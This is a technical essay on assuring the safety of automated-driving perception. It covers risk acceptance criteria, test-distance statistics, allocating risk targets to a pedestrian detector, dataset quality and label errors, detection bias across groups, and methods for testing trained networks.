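- Positive risk balance requires the vehicle to cause less harm than the human driving it replaces, so it needs accident statistics.

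The UN and British rules use a fifth benchmark, the careful human driver. It is harder to quantify because accident statistics also include careless drivers.

A system that drives in motorway traffic jams shows how these can give different results. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first level 3 system, which does this job at up to 60 km/h. The paper's worked example assumes 1.0 deaths per 100 million hours of manual driving. Suppose a new system would cause 0.8 in the same number of hours. The limits below use that human average and, for MEM, the railway convention. The other figures behind them are invented.

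| Criterion | Limit, in deaths per 100 million hours | Verdict on a system at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 1.0, the average human driver | Pass |
| The same with a safety factor of 2 | 0.5 | Fail |
| GAMAB | 0.6, the rate of an approved rival | Fail |
| Careful human driver | 0.7, with drunk, tired and distracted drivers left out | Fail |
| MEM | 5.0, for a passenger who spends 200 hours a year in jams | Pass |
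| ALARP | None, but a cheap extra sensor would cut the rate to 0.6 | Fail until the sensor is fitted |

Under MEM, a traffic-jam system five times as deadly as the average driver would be acceptable, because MEM limits a person's yearly risk and people spend few hours a year in traffic jams. ALARP is the only one of these criteria under which a vehicle can be rejected for lacking an improvement its maker could reasonably have made.

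Even when only one rationale is used, people can disagree about how to apply it. Werling and colleagues use positive risk balance with a safety factor above 1, and apply it separately to three levels of injury. They exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. That is reasonable, but the human baseline has to exclude the same kind of collision, or the comparison will be biased in the system's favor. They also point out that restricting a system to easier conditions can make the criterion stricter, since human drivers also crash less in those conditions.

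All the averages in the table could hide a danger to one group of road users. ISO 21448 partly guards against this by requiring that no known scenario could lead to unreasonable risk "for specific road users", as quoted by Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. They also note that the standard never requires developers to quantify risk. A developer may argue entirely in words, although most of the examples in the standard are numerical.

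### How far a car would have to drive

The most direct way to check a rate is to drive and count. Suppose the criterion is one collision per 3.85 million km. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a vehicle exactly at the limit has a probability of e^(−d/3.85) of driving d million km without one. For 95% confidence, the team wants that probability to be no more than 5%, so that a clean run is hard to put down to luck. This gives

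d = 3.85 × ln 20 = 3.85 × 3.00 ≈ 11.5 million km.

The factor of three is the same for any target rate. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h for eight hours a day would need more than nine months.

The test can also fail vehicles that are safer than required. A vehicle twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of completing the distance without a collision, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A developer therefore needs a vehicle much safer than the criterion, or luck, to pass at the first attempt.

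If a team plans to tolerate one collision, the test distance has to satisfy e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, where m is the number of collisions expected over that distance from a vehicle exactly at the limit. This gives m = 4.74, which raises the distance to 18.3 million km. Tolerating two collisions takes 24.2 million km. The team has to choose how many to tolerate before the test starts. If it plans for none but responds to a collision by extending the test to 18.3 million km, a vehicle exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance. Under the original plan the vehicle has failed, and Betschinske and colleagues say that a new test must begin, after a modification if the event was serious enough.

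ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's own example uses 67%, at which 4.3 million km of driving would be enough. By using that level, a developer could cut the driving by more than 60% without improving the car, so a claimed rate means little without its confidence level.

A software change raises a different problem, because the calculation assumes one constant rate. The kilometres before the change were driven by a different system, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes in architecture or functions can shift behaviour significantly. Unless the team can show that a change does not affect the relevant behaviour, the safe course is to restart the count, which means a company that updates its network every month would never finish a nine-month test. The team can reuse some of the earlier work by replaying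 old sensor recordings through the new software, but it then has to show that the recordings still represent what the new version will encounter.

Testing against a target for deaths takes an impractical amount of driving. Showing a rate of one death per 100 million hours would take 300 million hours without a death, or a thousand cars driving day and night for 34 years. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "Approval Trap". Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of shortening such tests and found gaps or serious shortcomings in all of them, and nothing that could replace road driving completely.

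### From harm to hazardous behaviour

Counting hazardous vehicle behaviour, which is more frequent than the harm it causes, can shorten the test. An annex to ISO 21448 derives an acceptable rate for this behaviour by dividing the acceptable rate of harm by three probabilities: that someone is exposed to the behaviour, that nobody avoids the accident, and that the injury is severe.

An automated car may brake hard for a pedestrian who does not exist. Suppose the criterion is at most one serious injury per 100 million km from such false braking. Suppose also that another vehicle is close behind in one case in ten, its driver fails to stop in one of five such cases, and one in ten of the resulting collisions causes a serious injury. Then one false braking in 500 causes a serious injury, so the car may brake falsely once per 200,000 km. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 600,000 km without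 a false braking, while testing the injury criterion directly would take 300 million km without a serious injury.

Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, find three flaws in this division.

First, the probabilities have to take account of everything earlier in the chain. Fast, dense traffic makes it more likely both that someone is close behind and that a collision is severe, so multiplying separate averages can understate the risk. Second, several behaviours can cause the same harm. If the car also injures people by swerving, only part of the risk budget can be allocated to false braking. Third, the probabilities depend on the vehicle. The paper's example is a car hit by ice sliding off a lorry. A system that chooses motorways more often will follow more lorries, so data from other cars may not apply to it.

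One proposal is to add up the risk over every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event. This is more accurate, but each term needs its own estimate, and most estimates depend on the system. The flaws are in an example in ISO 21448, not in a binding clause. They still matter because under UN Regulation No. 157 assessors should be competent in ISO 21448, and compliance with the standard counts as a state-of-the-art safety assessment under German rules.

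### The missing link, step by step

A tolerable rate of false or late braking is still a requirement on the car, and the perception team needs a requirement on the detector. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, observed that people rarely justified how they got from one to the other. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give the example of an earlier safety case template in which nothing connected the top-level claim, about crashes per million miles, to the bottom-level claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images.

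Their method supplies the connection in five steps.

1. Set a limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash, assuming that the rest of the system works as designed.
2. Divide this limit among hazardous patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. Reserve some of the limit for patterns that nobody has identified.
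3. Express the risk of each pattern as a product: how often the scenario occurs, how likely the errors are when it does, and how likely a crash is after the errors. Show separately that no crash can follow in this scenario without those errors.
4. Split the probability of the errors by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain, light or crowding.
5. Convert sequences of errors into a limit on errors in single frames, which is something a tester can measure.

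Unlike ordinary recall, the resulting metric counts only dangerous misses, so a detector is not penalised for overlooking a parked car 80 metres away on a side street. The team can also reuse the structure after retraining, because a new network changes only the frame-level results and everything above them can be recalculated.

Salay and colleagues tried the method on a lidar detector and one pattern, a stopped car ahead. Their simulated vehicle drove at up to 40 km/h and processed ten frames a second. Using physics and simulation, they found that in the worst case, losing the brakes for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, would cause a crash. The tracking software kept tracking an object for nine missed frames before dropping it, so a crash needed at least 14 missed frames. The longest approach lasted 55 frames.

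They then measured how often the detector missed the car ahead, using recordings from a German city in clear summer daylight.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 in 100,000 | 2.06 in 1,000 |

The chance of a dangerous sequence, weighted by how common crowds are, is about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Almost 90% of that comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because the sample is so small. With three misses in only 67 frames, the true miss rate could be much higher. The developers can now see that they need more data from crowded scenes, which a single recall figure could not have shown them.

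Salay and colleagues state their final result as a probability of 2.2 in 10 million per frame, or per tenth of a second. They assumed a junction every 500 metres and a stopped car at every junction, so this result allows about one crash every 5,000 km. That rate is a deliberately pessimistic upper limit, and the study was a demonstration, but no authority would accept it as a safety target.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent from one frame to the next. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it every time. If one stopped car in 1,000 were unusual in this way, these cars alone would bring the risk to 1 in 1,000 per approach, ten times the calculated limit.

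### Dividing a budget for pedestrians

Suppose a vehicle may dangerously fail to detect a pedestrian once per 100 million km, and meets a pedestrian in a critical position once per 1,000 km. It then has 100,000 critical encounters for each permitted failure, so the permitted probability of failure is 1 in 100,000 per encounter.

The example also assumes that the camera detector has the whole budget and that no other sensor helps it. Each encounter is assumed to have a decisive moment of three frames, and a miss is dangerous only if the detector fails in all three. The detector's recall is assumed to be 99.5% per frame, measured on the same kinds of people that the vehicle will meet.

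| If misses in successive frames are | Chance of missing all three | Compared with the budget | Recall per frame that would just meet the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.005³, or 1.25 in 10 million | 80 times better | About 97.8% |
| Fully correlated | 0.005, or 1 in 200 | 500 times worse | 99.999% |

The detector is the same in both rows, and its recall can't be used to tell which row applies. A tester needs the original order of the frames for that, and loses it by shuffling the dataset before scoring.

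Real misses fall somewhere between these two extremes, but independence is a poor default assumption because frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. Whatever makes the detector miss a person in one frame, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge or a bicycle at her side, is usually still there in the next. If misses are fully correlated in just one encounter in 500 and independent in the rest, the detector has already used up its risk budget.

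Dividing the target does not reduce the amount of ordinary driving needed to prove it, either. Showing a miss probability of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes 300,000 encounters without a dangerous miss. At one encounter per 1,000 km, collecting them would take 300 million km, the same distance as a direct test of the original target. The benefit is that encounters can also be collected from recordings made by many human-driven cars, on a test track or in simulation. With any of these methods, the encounters may not resemble those on the road.

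Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues divide a risk target in a similar way for a camera that keeps a car centred in its lane on an American highway. They start with a limit of 1 failure in 100 million hours, where a failure means leaving the safe area, and allocate a little under half of that to perception. The estimated position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row. From this they derive that the network needs a recall above 91.0% and a precision above 99.5%. Recall can be lower than in the pedestrian example partly because the software may extrapolate a lane marking for up to 0.94 seconds, and lanes seldom change suddenly.

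Their model lets errors build up from frame to frame instead of treating them as independent, and the required accuracy is 97.3%. They then settle on 88.9%, citing protection elsewhere in the system and offline test results, and leave the full derivations to later work. So the requirements can be traced on paper from the vehicle to the network, but the reader has to trust the engineers' judgment at one of the most important steps.

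They don't use probabilities for failures that occur every time a particular input appears. Developers must eliminate these failures, and must go back through the safety process if they find any reproducible failure during validation. This is the right rule for the person in the dark coat, provided that somebody discovers the failure before release.

### Targets that nobody has divided

These examples come from research, and Werling and colleagues argue that no standard explains how to make the division. ISO 21448 suggests that developers of level 3 systems and above break a vehicle-level criterion down into component performance, but in their view it "stays vague" on how, and does no more than mention essential methods such as stochastic simulation. ISO/PAS 8800 then assumes that someone has already made the division under the two older standards and assigned the results to the AI component.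 They say this has not happened for level 3 systems.

They illustrate the division with several scenarios. In one, the car ahead steers around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane, leaving the automated car to face it. They assume that this happens once in 50 hours, that the car will always crash if it does not react, and that one such crash in ten is fatal. Without any reaction there would be two deaths per 1,000 hours. They allow this scenario one death per billion hours, so the system may fail in 1 of every 2 million cases. Estimating a probability that low takes about 2 million failure-free trials, which is far too many to stage or wait for, so BMW shared the task among redundant sensors. ISO 26262's table assigns the same event only ASIL B, so an integrity level cannot replace the calculation.

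The risk budget for each scenario is provisional, and engineers can reallocate it between scenarios as results come in. They can also use part of it to accept risks without setting requirements to reduce them. Werling and colleagues accept the risk of a tree falling in front of the car without any countermeasure, because they estimate it at 0.6 serious injuries per billion hours. In another example, they advise dropping automatic lane changes because the failure rate the budget would require looks unrealistic for the planned sensors.

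The criticism is largely fair. ISO/PAS 8800 has good reason to start from requirements on the component, since it is about AI components, and it has the team report back when the network cannot meet them. But this feedback can only correct a division of the risk target that has already been made. If a car maker asks a supplier to "detect pedestrians reliably", the supplier has no numerical target to report as unachievable.

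Nobody from the ISO group seems to have answered Werling and colleagues directly. The closest reply comes from Simon Burton, who led the work on ISO/PAS 8800 and co-wrote the lane-centring study. That study agrees with much of their criticism. It says that most approaches either treat machine learning as a black box or assume that the requirements come from elsewhere, and it offers its own chain of requirements as a first detailed remedy. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which would allow stronger statements about whether the requirements are complete. They also expect some uncertainty to remain whatever engineers do. On that view, a better standard could explain how to divide a risk target, but could not guarantee that a system meeting each part would meet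 the overall target.

A correctly divided target can still mislead if it applies only on average. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that ISO 21448 uses "performance targets" for parts of a system without defining the term, and that none of the earlier work it reviews examines whether a target met in one condition is also met in another. Suppose the pedestrian detector has a recall of 99.9% by day, when 90% of the encounters happen, and 95.9% at dusk. Its average recall is still 99.5%. Even if its misses are independent, a person crossing at dusk faces about seven times the permitted chance of a dangerous miss, while the vehicle as a whole stays within its budget.

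## Specifying and checking the data

A separate recall target for dusk is useful only if the data include enough correctly labeled pedestrians at dusk. The same is true of every other condition, so the evidence for a detector depends heavily on decisions about data that the team made long before the tests.

### Why an approver has to read the dataset like a specification

Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, so the training images and their labels define one instead. The labeling instructions therefore serve as a design document. KITTI, a widely used set of German street images, has one class for pedestrians and another for sitting people. With classes like these, a labeler could label a wheelchair user as a sitting person. If the shuttle's braking software reacted only to the pedestrian class, an official could not tell that from the written requirement "detect pedestrians".

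The test data in effect specify the operational design domain (ODD). An approver can read a written specification in a day or two but cannot look through half a million images. The approver therefore needs the labeling instructions, the number of examples for each condition, an independent check of a sample of labels, and a record of which version of the data each network was trained on.

### Describing the ODD in attributes

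The team needs a list of conditions before it can count examples for each one. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), provides a hierarchy with three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery includes road types, junctions and surfaces. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The shuttle's ODD might include cobbled streets, allow rain up to a stated rate and exclude snow.

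The standard distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the actual conditions where the vehicle is deployed. According to the standard, no practical ODD definition will capture all of these conditions. For example, the town may hold a Christmas market that the shuttle's ODD does not mention. Developers must compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse coverage, but the standard does not include test procedures for the individual attributes.

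ASAM (2025), an association that develops technical standards for the car industry, published a matching data format called OpenODD in April 2025. Engineers can use it to write an ODD as structured text or a table that software can read, with rules that include or exclude conditions. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a Volkswagen engineer described how the group's autonomous-mobility business is implementing it. If the team tags its recordings with the same attributes, a program can list the conditions that the recordings don't cover. The tags still have to be right, because the program will count a downpour as light rain if somebody tagged it that way.

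### Why nobody can cover every combination

Suppose the shuttle team chooses ten attributes, such as light, rainfall, clothing and posture, and gives each five values, making 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports that each carefully checked pedestrian label took about 229 seconds of annotators' time, with 104 spent drawing the box and 125 checking what was in it. At that rate, labeling one pedestrian per combination would take about 620,000 hours, or more than 350 years of work for one person. Excluding impossible combinations, such as heavy snow in hot weather, would reduce the total, but ten attributes is a short list, and one example per combination is far too few to estimate an error rate.

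Pairwise coverage is a common compromise. It requires every value of each attribute to appear at least once with every value of each other attribute. Any two attributes have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, and a test case can contain only one of them, so the team needs at least 25 cases. A single case covers one pair for every two attributes, so a few dozen cases are enough for all ten.

Pairwise testing needs fewer cases because it doesn't try to cover combinations of three or more values. Ten attributes with five values each form 120 groups of three, and each group has 125 combinations, for a total of 15,000. A set of 40 cases can contain at most 40 × 120 = 4,800 of these, or 32%. For example, the woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, at night, away from a crosswalk. A pairwise set could include every pair of these conditions without including all three together.

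Coverage also can't reveal attributes missing from the list. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from earlier work: how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the team's scenario categories. The second can expose a missing attribute. For example, if 3% of the recordings fit no category, the list is incomplete.

### Realistic proportions and rare people

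Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, raises the more basic objection that combinatorial selection ignores how often each case occurs. In his example, a network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both testers worked correctly, but a German customer should expect 90.7%, because Germany has about four cats to every three dogs.

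His remedy is to add probabilities to the ODD description. The team states how common each value is and how the attributes depend on one another (for example, snow is more likely in winter), and software draws test cases in those proportions. This is sound where the frequencies are known, but the team would probably have to guess how often people push bicycles across unlit roads.

A dataset with realistic proportions also contains very few examples of rare groups. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair. Showing 99.5% recall for wheelchair users at 95% confidence takes about 600 independent examples without a miss, so a representative dataset would need about 300,000 pedestrians. It is much cheaper to collect extra examples of wheelchair users, report their recall separately, and reweight the results to realistic proportions when calculating overall recall.

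The shuttle's dataset requirements could then look like this:

| Property | Requirement | A failure that a simple count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images from the shuttle's own camera position, on streets like those of its route | Thousands of good images, all from the height of a passenger car |
| Completeness | Every ODD value, plus the combinations that the safety analysis marks as dangerous | Plenty of night and plenty of rain, but no rainy nights |
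| Balance | Enough people in each group to measure recall separately | 600 images of the same three wheelchair users |
| Accuracy | A stated limit on missing, misplaced and wrong labels | Labelers who always skip half-hidden children |

Data relevant to a shuttle is hard to find. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, found no large public dataset recorded from city buses, and most road datasets come from passenger cars. They warn that a higher camera position can make detectors trained on car data less reliable.

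Their process starts from the scenarios a vehicle must handle, derives an ODD, finds what existing datasets lack, and plans recordings to fill the gaps. Free map data can locate cobbled streets and tram crossings, and weather services help to some extent. But nobody can look up where people will walk or where temporary roadworks will appear, so the team has to record these as it encounters them. Data on people matters most for a pedestrian detector, so the team could pay volunteers to walk the route with pushchairs and crutches, though people who know about the camera may behave differently.

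### How many labels are wrong

Penquitt and colleagues checked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 KITTI images. Annotators marked every human they could find, and at least eleven people then judged whether each was real and whether they were standing or walking. The original labels were missing or badly placed for at least 18% of pedestrians, even under strict criteria. The figure rose to 49% when every visible pedestrian was counted, including tiny ones and those in areas that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabeled. Much of the difference depends on which pedestrians are counted, so a dataset requirement has to define this before anyone can measure accuracy.

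A larger follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), covered several object classes in four datasets, two of which show street scenes. Experts searched samples of images for unlabelled objects.

| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects missing from the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Objects still missing after careful relabeling | 11.6% | 3.8% |
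| Clear, larger objects missing, relative to the number of original labels | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The first KITTI figure again includes the areas left unlabeled on purpose. The last row counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, so most of the missing objects are small or ambiguous. Whether these omissions matter depends on the vehicle. In KITTI's images, an adult is 40 pixels tall at roughly 30 metres. The shuttle can stop well within that distance from 20 km/h but not from 50 km/h, so at the higher speed it would need to detect some of the people the labelers skipped.

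Software can find only some of the label errors. In the 2025 study, automatic methods missed up to 66% of them, mainly because the methods rely on a detector that misses many of the same people. In the 2026 comparison, the best method ranked unlabeled detections by the detector's confidence. On Cityscapes it found 44% of the errors, and 72% of its alarms were false. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports that a network trained on deliberately planted errors outperformed earlier methods, but the 2026 comparison did not include that network.

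Low-quality relabeling strategies added more errors than they removed. In one, annotators answered only the question "Is it a pedestrian?", which took 38 seconds per person and introduced several hundred new errors.

An auditor should have people label the pedestrians in a random sample again, without seeing the existing labels. If they find 600 pedestrians, each from a separate scene, and all of them already have labels, then the share of pedestrians without a label is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. This check is affordable, and it also helps make the detector's recall figure reliable, because recall is measured against the labels.

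### Who gets missed more often

Even when a dataset's labels are accurate, detectors can miss some people more often than others. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and used annotations of body joints to sort the pedestrians by posture. The detectors were worse at finding people who stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or appeared from the side. The side view is the most worrying because a person crossing the road is side-on to an approaching vehicle.

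Hidden legs raised the miss rate more than a hidden head or upper body did. Cascade R-CNN, the best detector, missed 8.1% of pedestrians at a medium confidence setting. Its miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible. Parked cars hide the legs, so the shuttle's dataset needs many examples of people stepping out from behind them. Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest differences between groups, which suggests that a better network can help too, not just better data.

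Detection also varies with age and light. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors and found a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults. It found no significant difference by gender or skin tone on average, but at night six of the eight detectors were significantly worse at finding women. A team that compared groups only in daylight could have reported that men and women were equally safe.

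Some groups of road users are labeled in few datasets, so there is little to report about them. An auditor can ask for the recall for wheelchair users, for example, only if someone has labeled them as such. ISO 34503 names people with disabilities or reduced mobility among vulnerable road users, but *PMMA* (2026) notes that few public datasets distinguish pedestrians who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. It supplies more than 28,000 images in nine categories to help fill this gap.

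### Keeping the test data independent

Training and test images should come from different days and, where possible, different streets and people. If the team shuffles all its frames and sets aside a fifth for testing, almost every test image will be nearly identical to a training image taken a tenth of a second earlier. The detector can then score well by recognising a particular coat on a particular corner. On a fixed shuttle route, training and test data have to share the same streets, so separating them by date and season matters more.

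A test set also becomes less independent when developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions of a network. If a team tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the best test score, it has partly fitted the network to the test. Wiesbrock recommends a testing process separate from development that treats the network as a black box. For example, the testers can hold back a locked test set and use it only for the release candidate.

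The training and test labels also need to be produced independently. If labelers follow the same instructions to skip half-hidden children in both sets, the detector learns to ignore those children, and the test counts this as correct. Using separate labelers would not solve this if they follow the same instructions, so someone outside the development team should also review the instructions.

### When synthetic data should count

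Synthetic images come from a simulator or from software that alters real photographs. Developers can use them to show a child running out from behind a van without putting a child at risk, or to vary the lighting while keeping everything else the same. A simulator also stores the position of every person in the scenes it generates, so no one is left unlabelled, but the images may still be unrealistic.

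Synthetic images used for training can be held to a modest standard of proof. The team adds them to the training data and checks whether recall improves on real images the network has never seen. It should check each group separately, because results could improve in rain but worsen at night. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which describes a pipeline for generating labeled sensor data, finds that performance depends significantly on how well the viewpoint and setting of the training data match those of the test data. Images generated from the shuttle's camera height could therefore be useful where no public dataset exists.

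For testing, the team has to show that the detector fails on synthetic images when it would fail on real ones. Suppose it recreates 200 real crossings, each with one person, in a simulator, and the detector misses 20 people in each version. If only two people are missed in both, the overlap is no better than chance, since the detector misses a tenth of the people in the simulator and a tenth of 20 is two. The simulator would then not help the team find out which people the detector misses, even though the miss rates are equal.

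Even good agreement between simulated and real data covers only the conditions compared. Ullrich and colleagues want to return gradually from simulation to the real world, improving both the simulator and the system along the way. Until the team has compared synthetic heavy rain with real heavy rain, results from the synthetic data can help it decide where to look for failures but should not count towards a claimed miss rate.

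### What the standards ask for and what they leave to the auditor

ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety, so work on a dataset includes analysing how faults in it could cause harm. It explains why a missing label matters but was not written as a catalogue of measurements.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series comes from the committee for AI in general and starts from data quality. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the second part, defines measures for 23 characteristics, including accuracy, completeness, balance, relevance and representativeness. These measures apply as much to a shop's sales records as to driving data. Balance and representativeness also conflict, as the wheelchair example shows, so a team has to decide which one each dataset should serve. The third part sets requirements for managing data quality. SGS, which certifies organisations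 against this part, describes the requirements as generic. A certificate would show that the shuttle company has a process for finding bad labels, which is worth having, but it would not show that few bad labels remain.

The two approaches fit together well because a team can use ISO/PAS 8800 to identify which data properties matter for safety and ISO/IEC 5259-2 to help measure them. But an auditor can't use either document to determine how many labels may be missing, how many wheelchair users the data must include or how closely synthetic rain must resemble real rain. ISO/PAS 8800 avoids detailed limits on principle, and ISO/IEC 5259-2 leaves organisations to pursue their own data quality objectives.

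The shuttle team therefore has to propose the limits and derive them from the detector's allowed miss rate. If that rate is 0.5%, a dataset with 3% of its labels missing is not good enough to check whether the detector meets it. The team should write the limits down before collecting the data, and an auditor would have good reason to reject any limits set after the team had counted its images.

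## Testing the trained network and stating how uncertain the result is

The shuttle team has documented the limits of its data and reserved a test set, so it can now find out how well the detector works. It can use six kinds of test evidence, each supporting a different claim.

| Evidence | What it measures | Claim it can support | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test on held-out data | Shares of missed people and false reports | The miss rate is below a limit on roads like those in the data | Collecting and labeling independent examples | The real roads may differ from the data |
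| Test under a known triggering condition | Performance in, say, low sun | The team has dealt with this weakness | Staging the condition or waiting for it | It leaves out conditions that nobody has listed |
| Robustness test | How much noise, blur or fog the detector tolerates | Modest changes in the picture do not cause misses | Mostly computing time | Artificial fog may not resemble real fog |
| Formal verification | Whether any input in a defined set breaks a rule | No change of this kind and size causes a miss in this image | Heavy computing, even for small networks | The set may exclude the changes that matter on the road |
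| Explanation methods | Which parts of an image influenced the output | The detector responds to people and not to the background | Experts' time | A plausible explanation may be wrong |
| Simulation | Behaviour in scenes that software generates | The system copes with rare or dangerous scenes | Building and validating the simulator | The detector may fail in different scenes in reality |

### Counting misses on held-out data

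*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides a perception test into scenarios, criteria with metrics, and reference data that show what was really there. The reference data can be labels drawn by people or the output of better sensors recording the same scene. The review covers literature up to late 2020 and concludes that researchers had not sufficiently solved any of the three parts or worked out how they fit together.

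The reviewed rules set few requirements. A draft of UL 4600 required at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. Those rates don't show whether the detector misjudged a person's speed or mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, so a team has to measure those errors separately. UN Regulation No. 157 requires tests with small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the sensors' field of view, and lets the testing service choose the details.

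A team can easily repeat this kind of test by replaying the same recordings through every new version of the network. But a recording does not change when the vehicle brakes, so the test cannot show what the camera would have captured next.

A sensor that misses nothing in testing may still have a miss rate above zero. Werling and colleagues imagine three sensors that miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times in 1,000 representative encounters. They estimate the miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, in effect adding one success and one failure to each record. They also note that no current perception system can meet a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre" with certainty. Intensive testing will always turn up violations, so the result has to be stated as a probability.

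That probability holds only under the conditions of the test. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, treat it as part of a contract in which the detector does its job if certain assumptions hold, and the safety argument must also cover what happens if they do not. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians through a clean lens and 60% through a dirty one, and the lens is dirty 5% of the time. Overall recall is then 0.95 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 97.5%, whereas a test set recorded only through clean lenses would give 99.5%.

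### Giving more weight to dangerous misses

Mean average precision, the usual main score for detectors, counts a pedestrian 80 metres away the same as one directly in front of the shuttle. Task-aware metrics weight each person by distance, speed and the vehicle's path. At 20 km/h, the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second and needs about 8 metres to stop. A simple task-aware metric would give no weight to a person who could not reach the shuttle's path before it passes, assuming that people move at up to 2 metres per second. Anyone else would get a weight of 1 within the stopping distance and, beyond it, 8 divided by their distance in metres.

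| Pedestrian | Could they be in the path in time? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m ahead, in the path | Already there | 1.0 |
| 16 m ahead, 3 m to the side | Yes, the shuttle takes 2.9 seconds to arrive | 0.5 |
| 5 m ahead, 3 m to the side | No, the shuttle takes 0.9 seconds to arrive | 0 |
| 80 m ahead, in the path | Already there | 0.1 |

A detector that misses one of the four people has an ordinary recall of 75%, whichever person it misses. Its weighted recall is 1.5/1.6, or 94%, if it misses the most distant person, but 0.6/1.6, or 38%, if it misses the person 8 metres ahead. Testers can weight false detections in a similar way, since the shuttle brakes for one in its lane but not for one on a balcony.

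The weights depend on the vehicle. At 50 km/h, with a stopping distance of 39 metres, the most distant pedestrian's weight would rise from 0.1 to about 0.5. The weights also rely on assumptions that can be wrong. A child running at 4 metres per second would cover 3 metres before the shuttle had travelled 5, yet the metric gives a child in that position no weight. The team should therefore assume that pedestrians can move fast, and should also publish the unweighted misses.

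A weighted score is still an average across situations. *CUBICS* (2026) argues against using one global failure probability for a safety-relevant network and proposes estimates that depend on the situation. For the shuttle, that would mean calculating weighted recall separately for dusk, rain and crowds, each with its own sample size.

### Difficult conditions and altered images

A test under a triggering condition is most informative when only that condition changes. The shuttle team could film 200 people crossing the same street twice, once with the sun behind the camera and once with low sun in front of it. Suppose the detector misses 12 people only when there is glare and two only when there is none. If glare made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 77 such tests. After changing the network, the team should repeat the test with new people.

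Robustness tests alter existing images. The tester takes pictures in which the detector finds every person, adds noise, blur, rain or fog in small steps, and records the level at which the detector starts to miss people. The original labels stay valid, so a few thousand pictures can yield many tests. However, the alterations can be unrealistic. A filter that whitens the whole picture evenly doesn't reproduce the way real fog scatters headlights, and a detector trained with the same filter can pass the test without having learned much about real fog.

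In a harsher version, the tester uses the network's own weights to calculate which tiny changes to the pixels would most disrupt its output. *LipSSD* (2026) uses such "white-box" attacks to study whether a detector is more robust when parts of it are limited in how sharply they can react to a change in their input. Even if one attack causes no misses, a stronger one might. The shuttle is much more likely to encounter fog than a calculated pattern of pixel noise, so for ordinary road safety I would rank the weather tests higher.

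### Proving properties mathematically

If an attack fails to find an input that makes the network break a stated rule, such an input may still exist. Formal verification can prove that no input in a defined set breaks the rule, or it may find one that does.

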